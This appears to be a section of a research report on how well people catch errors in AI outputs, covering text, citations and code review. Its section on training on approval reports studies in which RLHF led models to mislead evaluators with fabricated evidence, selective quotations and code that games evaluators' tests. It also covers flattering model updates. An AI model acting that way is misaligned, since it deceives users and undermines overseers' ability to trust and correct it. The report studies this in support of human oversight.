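Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes to test when people check an AI's answers. Across five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits was the real one, usually with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted, which in this report's terms is one minus the catch rate.

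In small and medium mazes, highlighting the AI's path made no clear difference. In the largest (50 by 50 squares), people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the path. Following a line through a maze of that size takes much less work than solving it. When the researchers wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right" and so on), people did no better than with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

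People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that overreliance is not inevitable. People weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from being right, much as the cost formula would suggest.

Explanations were easy to check in the mazes because every wrong answer came with a path that visibly ran through a wall. But a language model can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, with no fault that a reader could spot by following along. Checking such an explanation may take as much work as checking the answer without it.

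### What people say they do

Much less is known about checking in everyday use, and most of the evidence is self-reported. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 on behalf of Google and the research institute of the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public-service campaigns. In an open-ended question, they asked whether people check AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 669 (75%) said they check at least sometimes, including 117 (13%) who said they always do, while 24% said they check rarely or not at all.

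These answers are self-reported, and the question followed several others about how often AI makes mistakes, which may have encouraged respondents to present themselves as careful. A "check" could be anything from a glance to a search for independent sources, and only 25% described comparing the results with another source.

About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts something they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit can let through mistakes that are hard to detect.

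The reasons people gave for not checking match terms in the cost formula. Some used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant tasks, so L was small. Some trusted the system, meaning they believed p was high. Others thought checking took too long, and one respondent wrote that it "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Trust is the weakest of these reasons, because people who stop checking also stop finding out how often the system is wrong. A few respondents said they checked at first but stopped as their trust grew.

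*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at work at least once a week. They said they had thought critically in 555 (about 59%) of the 936 examples they gave of using it. Critical thinking included setting goals and rewording requests as well as checking facts and testing code, so they probably verified the output less often than that.

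People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with roughly half the odds of critical thinking. People who were confident in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the output, reported more critical thinking. This suggests that people who can't do a task themselves, and so most need protection from an AI system's errors, may also be the least likely to question the result. But the survey measured only associations, and confidence in the AI may have been justified for many of the tasks.

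Some participants wanted to check the output but couldn't. Fifty-eight described difficulty inspecting it, for example because they didn't know the subject, and 44 mentioned lack of time. A sales representative with a daily quota said they had little time to think over the results. Eleven people considered critical thinking outside their job. One wrote marketing pages with ChatGPT and left the checking to another part of the team. This works only if those colleagues know that nobody has checked the text.

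### Reviewers who approve more over time

Records of actual reviews avoid the problem of self-report. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied reviews of pull requests that coding agents submitted to public software projects during about seven months of 2025. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and divided each person's reviews into ten groups from earliest to latest.

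Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the earliest group and 42.4% of the time in the latest. They also wrote 22% fewer inline comments (comments attached to particular lines of code), averaging 0.79 per review, down from 1.01. The share of reviews in which they requested changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews and found that only 52% of reviewers had become more approving, while 28% had become less so and 20% hadn't changed.

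Yu and colleagues considered three explanations:

- Reviewers learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more trust.
- Reviewers had growing backlogs and, after a delay, tended to settle on approval. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.
- Reviewers became habituated, meaning that they looked less closely after many reviews in which nothing went wrong.

They favoured habituation as the explanation, partly because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. They thought reviewers who had only gained trust would have approved more code but inspected it just as thoroughly.

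That inference is shaky. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would approve more of it and find less to comment on, even if they read as carefully as before. The study's main weakness is that it didn't measure code quality, and the four main agents all received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved.

They looked for indirect evidence. In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But improving agents would produce the same contrast. A statistical analysis also linked approval more closely to the number of reviews a person had done than to the calendar date, which counts against the idea that the agents improved. But each reviewer's count rises over time, so the two effects are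 hard to separate. A study that counted the bugs later found in the approved code could tell the explanations apart much better.

### When faults become rare

Reviewers can also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

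The first section's example assumed that a reviewer would still catch 70% of faults when faults became rarer, but the prevalence effect suggests that the rate would fall. Even so, a more accurate AI system would normally leave fewer errors. With the 2005 figures, a reviewer who checked 1,000 outputs would miss 35 of 500 faults if half the outputs were faulty, but only 3 of 10 if 1% were. The effect matters more when someone measures a reviewer's catch rate on a test full of faults and assumes it will hold in ordinary work, where faults may be much rarer.

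The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only one helped people detect more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It added short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had answered correctly.

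Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a similar remedy on people who label medical images for training AI systems. Participants looked for blasts, immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia, which appeared in 20% of the images they had to label. Epping and Caplin varied which images participants received feedback on. Participants missed fewer blasts when the feedback images showed blasts as often as normal cells. They also missed fewer when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no.

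A company could try something similar with AI outputs by slipping known faulty ones into a reviewer's queue and reporting afterwards whether the reviewer caught them. This may not work as well for text or code, because the reviewer has to notice many kinds of faults, including some they have never seen, whereas someone who labels cells knows what a blast looks like.

### Automation bias

Checking an AI's suggestion also differs from looking for faults without seeing a suggestion. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong dose suggested by software. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem the system didn't flag, as when a doctor overlooks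 a dangerous drug combination because no warning appeared.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment on how people check suggestions they believe come from an AI. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure presented as correct "according to the AI". The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made some wrong. Half the participants only had to say whether each figure was right. The others also had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one.

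The people who had to supply a value accepted more of the wrong figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this result as evidence of automation bias. But those participants also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was about the same or slightly better (68% against 66%). Having to find the right value may have discouraged some people from reporting an error and shown others that the AI had been right. Beck and colleagues presented every suggestion as the AI's, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more sceptical of the same figures from a coworker.

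Among participants who had answered an earlier survey, those with more favourable attitudes towards AI let more errors through. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, unlike the payments in the maze studies. This may be because the maze bonus rewarded every correct answer, whereas most people here could expect nothing however hard they tried. Low motivation also may not have been the problem, because participants did worst on errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

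Beck and colleagues also made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and this didn't change how people treated the next seven. That is some evidence against the idea that a few good answers make people careless, but three tables are a very short history compared with the months of reviewing in the pull request study.

It is still unclear how strong automation bias is outside experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported it and four that did not. Most of the nine tested people on tasks that they had no stake in or that weren't part of their work. For example, paid online participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent in studies of experts doing their usual kind of task. Those experts had better reasons to be careful and knew more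 about what a wrong answer looks like. Many users of AI chatbots are closer to the online participants, since they often ask about subjects they don't know well.

One way to reduce overreliance is to have people make their own decision before they see the AI's answer. In the cost formula, this means spending a good part of h on every task, including those the AI got right. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that such measures, which force people to think for themselves, have also made them reject more correct answers.

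Extra effort helps only if it goes into a check that could reveal the fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident in the results but missed defects with no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed those defects.

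## Catching errors in AI-written text

Suppose an AI system summarises a 60-page surveyor's report for someone buying a house. The summary might date the roof to 2015 when the report gives 1995. It might leave out the damp in the cellar. Or it might conclude that the house needs no major repairs, although the cracks it lists indicate a sinking foundation. The buyer can catch the wrong date by looking up one line. To find the missing damp, the buyer has to read the whole report, because nothing in the summary points to it. The facts behind the conclusion about repairs may all be correct, so only someone who knows what such cracks mean would question it.

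A reader who catches most false statements may still miss most omissions and flawed inferences. Experiments have mainly tested whether readers catch false statements and flawed inferences, and much less is known about omissions.

### False statements

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared AI explanations with search results as aids to fact-checking. They gave 80 online workers 20 claims each, half of them false, with no time limit. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them hard to judge. One group of 16 workers saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten paragraphs a search program had found in Wikipedia, and a third saw a verdict and short explanation from ChatGPT, which had received the same paragraphs.

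Workers without help judged 59% of the claims correctly. Accuracy was similar with search results (73%) and with ChatGPT's explanations (74%), but checking a claim took about 2.5 minutes with search results and only one minute with an explanation.

But ChatGPT was wrong about 22% of the claims, and workers rejected only 35% of its wrong verdicts, while also rejecting 13% of its correct ones. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, workers with search results were right 54% of the time and workers with no help 49%, so seeing a wrong explanation made workers less accurate than having no help. Workers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones. Many said the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted Wikipedia, or said they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

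At these rates, people checking 100 claims would make about 24 mistakes with explanations and 26 with search results. But about 14 of the 24 would be on claims that ChatGPT got wrong. People who consult the same system will therefore tend to make the same mistakes, so a colleague who also used it is a poor second check.

Si and colleagues also tried showing ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side, and showing its explanation together with the search results. Both made workers less likely to accept wrong explanations, but neither made them more accurate overall than search results alone. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and current models would get many more of these claims right. But a newer model still produces both the verdict and the explanation, so reading the explanation isn't an independent check.

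### Citations to works that don't exist

A fabricated citation is one of the easiest falsehoods to catch, because a reader can usually search for the title and see whether the work exists. Many people skip this check even when they are professionally responsible for the citations.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI systems made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. In nearly all of them, a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The database can't be used to calculate what share of fabrications courts catch, because it doesn't include the ones they missed.

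Of the 50 most recent decisions that Charlotin listed in early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. In another decision, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that don't exist. Invented material appeared in 42 of the 50, misrepresented cases in 15 and false quotations in 12. A search exposes an invented case, but finding a false quotation means opening the case, and finding a misrepresentation means reading and understanding it. These subtler errors may appear less often because AI systems make fewer of them or because courts miss more of them.

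The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

The decline may be smaller than it looks, because decisions can take months to reach the database. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database had only 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin therefore seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

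Output from specialist software still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article reporting error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up sources before answering. It also mentions a new US court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

Fabricated references are also spreading in academic papers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central, an open archive. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says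 analysis* (2026). Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a much higher estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched for 111 million references from four collections of papers and compared the share they couldn't find with the share before AI chatbots became widespread. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, or roughly one for every seven papers, at about 51 references per paper. They estimated that the four collections together gained 146,932 of these excess references in 2025.

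The estimates differ partly because the teams counted different things. Topaz's team counted only references that its system flagged as fabricated, and it left out references without a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper may well lack. Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated how many of the flagged references really were fabricated, but not how many fabrications it had missed. Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole excess to AI, so anything else that made references harder to find after 2022 would inflate their estimate. The true number probably lies between the two estimates.

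Automated checks can also produce many false alarms. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in a set of survey papers about language models were fabricated. A second audit put the rate at about 0.14% and traced the earlier figure to mistakes in extracting and classifying the references. When fabrications are that rare, even a detector that wrongly flags 1% of real references will flag about seven real ones for every fake.

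Moderators and journals let most hallucinated references through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references in papers submitted to arXiv, a site for papers that haven't been peer reviewed, got past its moderators, who don't systematically check references. The researchers also followed 2,241 biology papers from a similar site into journals, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review and editing.

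People who know how language models work still seem to miss errors in AI-written text. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found hallucinated references in nearly 300 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of three conferences on language technology, a field in which many authors and reviewers study these models.

Zhao and colleagues found that most papers with fake references have only a few among many real ones. If one reference in fifty is fake, a reviewer who looks up five has a 10% chance of finding it. Looking up all fifty could take most of an hour, even at a minute each, and most papers would turn out to have no fakes.

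The check takes authors much less effort, because anyone who opens a work before citing it has already confirmed that it exists. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers whose papers contained hallucinated references had published less than researchers with comparable papers. They suggest that less experienced authors have more trouble spotting a made-up title because they know the literature less well. Larger teams had lower rates of hallucinated references, perhaps because more people could notice them.

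### Omissions

*For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from recorded appointments, says that omissions may be especially hard to spot because clinicians have to notice what is missing.

Human checking can still improve such notes a great deal. The same review cites a study in which it cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. That figure covers all such errors, so it doesn't show how many omissions remained. Clinicians can also draw on their memory of the appointment. A colleague who reads only the note can't remember the patient mentioning an allergy, and a lawyer reading a summary of testimony they never heard has the same problem.

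*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes showing users the missing facts and unsupported claims in summaries of depositions, which are records of sworn testimony taken before a trial. Users can also look for missing facts themselves if they know what a document should cover. For instance, a tenant could list the rent, the notice period and the rules on repairs before opening an AI summary of a lease, then check that each is there. This works only for omissions the tenant can anticipate. If the summary left out an unusual clause that lets the landlord raise the rent every month, the tenant would have to read the lease to find it.

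### Flawed inferences

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to questions from a test of critical thinking. One question was whether a statement about democracy depended on a particular assumption. Seven of the answers were wrong because the researchers had planted an error in the final conclusion. They left the reasoning before it intact, so a careful reader could notice that the conclusion didn't match.

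Participants rejected an estimated 25% of wrong answers and 29% of correct ones when the answers were short, 54% and 19% when they were of medium length, and 31% and 21% when they were long. With short answers, they were no more likely to reject a wrong answer than a correct one, so their verdicts didn't help identify errors.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length explanations may help people think critically. The evidence is weak because only seven answers were wrong and each of the three explanation lengths appeared with different questions. One or two easy questions in the medium group could have produced the same pattern.

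Experts also follow wrong advice in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. When it was correct, radiologists at every experience level were right about 80% of the time. The experiment used images, not text, and a simulated AI that was wrong unusually often, but it suggests that automation bias can be strong even among experts doing a familiar kind of task.

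Doctors may also sense that an AI system's answer is wrong without being able to correct it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed patients with rare blood diseases before and after seeing a language model's answer. When the model's answer was misleading, their diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't help. But they tended to rate those answers poorly. A doctor whose diagnosis didn't change may have been wrong already and received no useful help, so an unchanged diagnosis isn't necessarily a sign of overreliance.

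*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial with more encouraging results. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical AI system. They usually identified the hallucinations, and they made fewer errors overall with AMIE's help. But the 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations they all missed.

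### Training on approval

People's judgments of AI outputs can also shape later outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Like any training on reviewers' verdicts, this can reward faults that the raters miss, such as invented statistics, even if neither the developers nor the model intended to deceive.

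Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to mislead people. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short programs. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which.

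For question answering, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The readers had three minutes per question, too little time to read the whole passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

After RLHF, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 or 9 percentage points in question answering, depending on the reward model, and by 14 points in programming, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The table compares these results with those of the other two text experiments.

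| Experiment | Time allowed | Faulty outputs | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, ChatGPT explanations | No limit | 22% | 35% | 13% |
| Friedman and colleagues, GPT-5 answers | No limit reported | 7 of 15 | 25% to 54% | 19% to 29% |
| Wen and colleagues, answers, reward model trained for the task | 3 minutes | About half | 59% before RLHF, 35% after | Not given; all wrong verdicts rose from 43% to 59% |
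| Wen and colleagues, answers, general reward model | 3 minutes | About half | 53% before, 30% after | Not given; all wrong verdicts rose from 41% to 48% |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | 10 minutes | About 65% before RLHF | 70% before, 52% after | Not given; all wrong verdicts rose from 31% to 46% |

After RLHF, the question-answering model produced more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and more convincing fabricated evidence. It also produced selective quotations from the passage, which can be accurate but still mislead because of what they leave out. Evaluators therefore also had to notice omissions, without enough time to read the passage.

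In programming, the training rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before it (558 seconds versus 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the lower catch rate.

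In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the original study's question-answering training. The software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model never saw the passages. The training therefore couldn't reliably reward correct answers, though it could still reward arguments that sounded right.

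Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, and full passages. Accuracy now rose along with the rewards, from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the programming training, although they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

This greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. The results are still useful evidence about people, because the evaluators accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right, even though they had the passage available. Similar conditions can arise outside the laboratory when people rate answers on subjects they don't know.

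Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased both satisfaction ratings and misleading language. On a test in which models advise shoppers, the trained model made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements.

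People may even prefer an AI system that argues for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers had instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. It could shift people's beliefs substantially in either direction, but when it argued for the conspiracy, participants rated it as more informative and reported more trust in AI afterwards. A later correction reversed the effect on their beliefs, but a system trained on their ratings would have learned to keep promoting conspiracies.

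## Catching errors in AI-written code

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to take 10% off any order of more than five items. The agent submits a pull request that adds the line `if items >= 5: total = total * 0.9`, with the description "Adds a 10% discount for orders of five or more items". A reviewer has to work out what the change is for, what it does when the program runs, and whether that matches what the shop needs.

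The error here occurs in the first step. The owner asked for a discount on orders of more than five items, but the code also discounts an order of exactly five. The pull request's description matches the code because it repeats the agent's misreading, so a reviewer can catch the error only by checking the original request.

To follow the effects, the reviewer can try a few values by hand, such as four, five and six items, and then look for other code that uses the total. A later line might give free delivery on orders above £50. A six-item order of £52 would now come to £46.80 after the discount, so the customer would lose free delivery. Longer changes are much harder to follow. Code with ten independent yes-or-no conditions can run in 1,024 different ways, and a reviewer will usually try only a handful.

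The last step fails when nobody has written down what the shop needs. A customer might order six items, get the discount and then return three. The request doesn't cover this, and no line in the pull request mentions refunds, so the reviewer has to think of the problem unprompted.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use language models to write code. The respondents found most bugs easy to identify, especially syntax errors, which break the rules of the programming language. The hardest to diagnose were misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions, and missing edge cases (unusual situations the code should have handled). Respondents could describe only the bugs they had eventually noticed, so hard-to-find bugs may be more common than their answers suggest.

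### What reviewers catch

In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, students caught 70% of the wrong programs before the model was trained on approval and 52% afterward. The students had an easier job than most code reviewers because each program was short and they didn't have to consider its effects on a larger codebase.

Larger changes are harder to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research linked the faults reviewers find to a change's size, how widely it is spread across the code, and how its author presents it. Reading time probably explains part of the effect of size. Someone who can follow 200 lines an hour needs about five minutes for a 17-line change and two and a half hours for a 500-line one. If they have half an hour for the longer change, they must read five times as fast or skip four fifths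 of it.

In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues sampled, more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged (added to the main program) in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for code written by people. Yu and colleagues, however, found that reviewers became more lenient during 2025. Both findings could be right, because more pull requests can get a review even as each review becomes less thorough.

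For 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent for it. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. That developer knows the request best, which helps them notice when the agent has misread it. But a developer who forgot about refunds when writing the request may well forget them again when reviewing the code.

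### How long the work takes

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

These times covered the whole task, including any time spent reading and correcting the AI's code. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. If AI saved 30 minutes of writing, then instructing it, waiting for it, and reviewing and correcting its output must have added about 49 minutes.

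That result is out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part. Time measurements had also become less reliable, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

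A shorter time doesn't necessarily mean that the same work took less effort. Some participants said the quality of their code, or how much they documented and tested it, depended on whether they had used AI. A developer who checks less thoroughly will finish sooner, and this will look like a productivity gain in an experiment that measures only time.

Estimates based on the amount of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and someone would have to review the code to confirm that. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

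### Code that passes its tests

Developers often rely on a test suite for part of the checking. METR (2026) examined whether AI-written code that passes its tests is good enough for maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source program. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from public projects with an automatic grader that runs tests on each solution. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, the newest from late 2025.

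The maintainers also reviewed a sample of the original human solutions, without being told who or what had written the code. The projects had merged all of these human solutions before the study, but the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore scored the models relative to that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests even with this adjustment, and between half and two-thirds without it.

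The 68% figure is also evidence of how reliable human review is. The human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average, and a maintainer had already accepted each one. If those original decisions were all correct, the reviewers wrongly rejected 32% of the solutions. That probably overstates their error rate, because a project's standards can change and the reviewers didn't have the automatic checks they would normally use. They also rated about 85% of the human solutions as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

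When the maintainers rejected AI code that had passed the tests, they usually said that it didn't solve the problem, that it broke something else in the program, or that its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. Tests can reveal the first two faults, but only in the situations they cover. They reveal little about whether code is easy to read or follows a project's standards.

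The shop's discount shows how a mistake can get past a test suite. Tests with three items and with ten would both pass, because `items >= 5` and `items > 5` give the same result for those orders. Only an order of exactly five exposes the mistake. If the agent also writes the tests, it may include that order but wrongly expect a discount, and the faulty code will pass.

Tests can also reject correct code. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed AI solutions that had failed the automatic grader on 27 problems, and the grader had rejected a valid solution for only one of them. In that sample, failing the tests was a much stronger sign of faulty code than passing them was of acceptable code. Other test suites may reject valid code more often. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to validate one particular change, so the tests can be too strict for a different solution that works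 equally well. For example, a test might require exact wording for an error message that the request never specified.

Maintainers may accept more code from newer models. Every model in the study is more than a year old, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Each model also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise the code after the first review. Test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at the best model of each period.

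### Faults outside the changed lines

Reviewers usually see a pull request as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. Some faults don't show up in the diff because they depend on code that the pull request doesn't change. For example, an agent might change a function to return prices in pounds instead of pence, and update every place in the project that uses it. If a separate invoicing program still expects pence, its invoices will be for a hundredth of the right amount. Only a reviewer who knows about that program can catch the error, because every line in the diff is correct.

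Reviewers can also miss code that breaks an unwritten convention. For example, a team may send payment requests in batches because the payment company once blocked them for sending too many. If an agent writes code that sends the requests one at a time, the code may pass every test and then fail on the first busy day. A reviewer who joined the team after the incident has no reason to suspect a problem.

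Other faults appear only when somebody changes the program later. An agent might write a second function to calculate sales tax because it didn't find the existing one. Both functions give the right answer today, so no test will reveal the problem. When the tax rate changes, a programmer may update one and miss the other. To prevent this, the reviewer has to know that the first function exists and foresee that the two may later give different answers.

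The information needed to catch these faults is outside the diff, so reading the diff more slowly doesn't help. Searching the code helps when another file uses a function by name, but not when two programs are connected only through a database or a habit. A codebase of 1,448 files has more than a million pairs of files that might affect each other. Most don't, but a reviewer needs to know which ones do. The reviewer's knowledge of the system therefore limits how many of these faults they can catch.

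Agarwal and colleagues came to a similar view after analysing a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. They propose that AI can make software better or worse depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises reviews. They based the theory on what programmers write about their work, not on measurements of code, and present it for other researchers to test.

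Programmers also learn how a system works by reviewing changes to it. Agarwal and colleagues studied programmers' writing and found that some worry teams will lose this understanding if agents write the code and people barely read it. If these programmers are right, approving a change quickly could make the team less able to spot faults in later ones.

### Translating Bun into Rust

Developers download Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner created it in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes having Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into another language, Rust, in May 2026. The work took 11 days with one engineer supervising, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun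 in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project's success.

He wanted to switch languages because of faults in how Bun handled memory. In Zig, the programmer has to release memory that the program has finished with. Releasing it twice, or using it after releasing it, can crash the program. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that could make these mistakes. It can therefore rule them out in every run of the program, which no number of tests could do. The exception is code that a programmer marks as "unsafe", which made up about 4% of Bun's Rust code in July.

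The translation added 1,009,272 lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would have needed about 5,000 hours to read them, or two and a half working years. Before starting on all 1,448 files, Sumner tried the translation process on three. He read the guide he and Claude had written for translating each Zig pattern, monitored the agents' output as they worked, and read much of the new code next to the original. Other instances of Claude reviewed every line.

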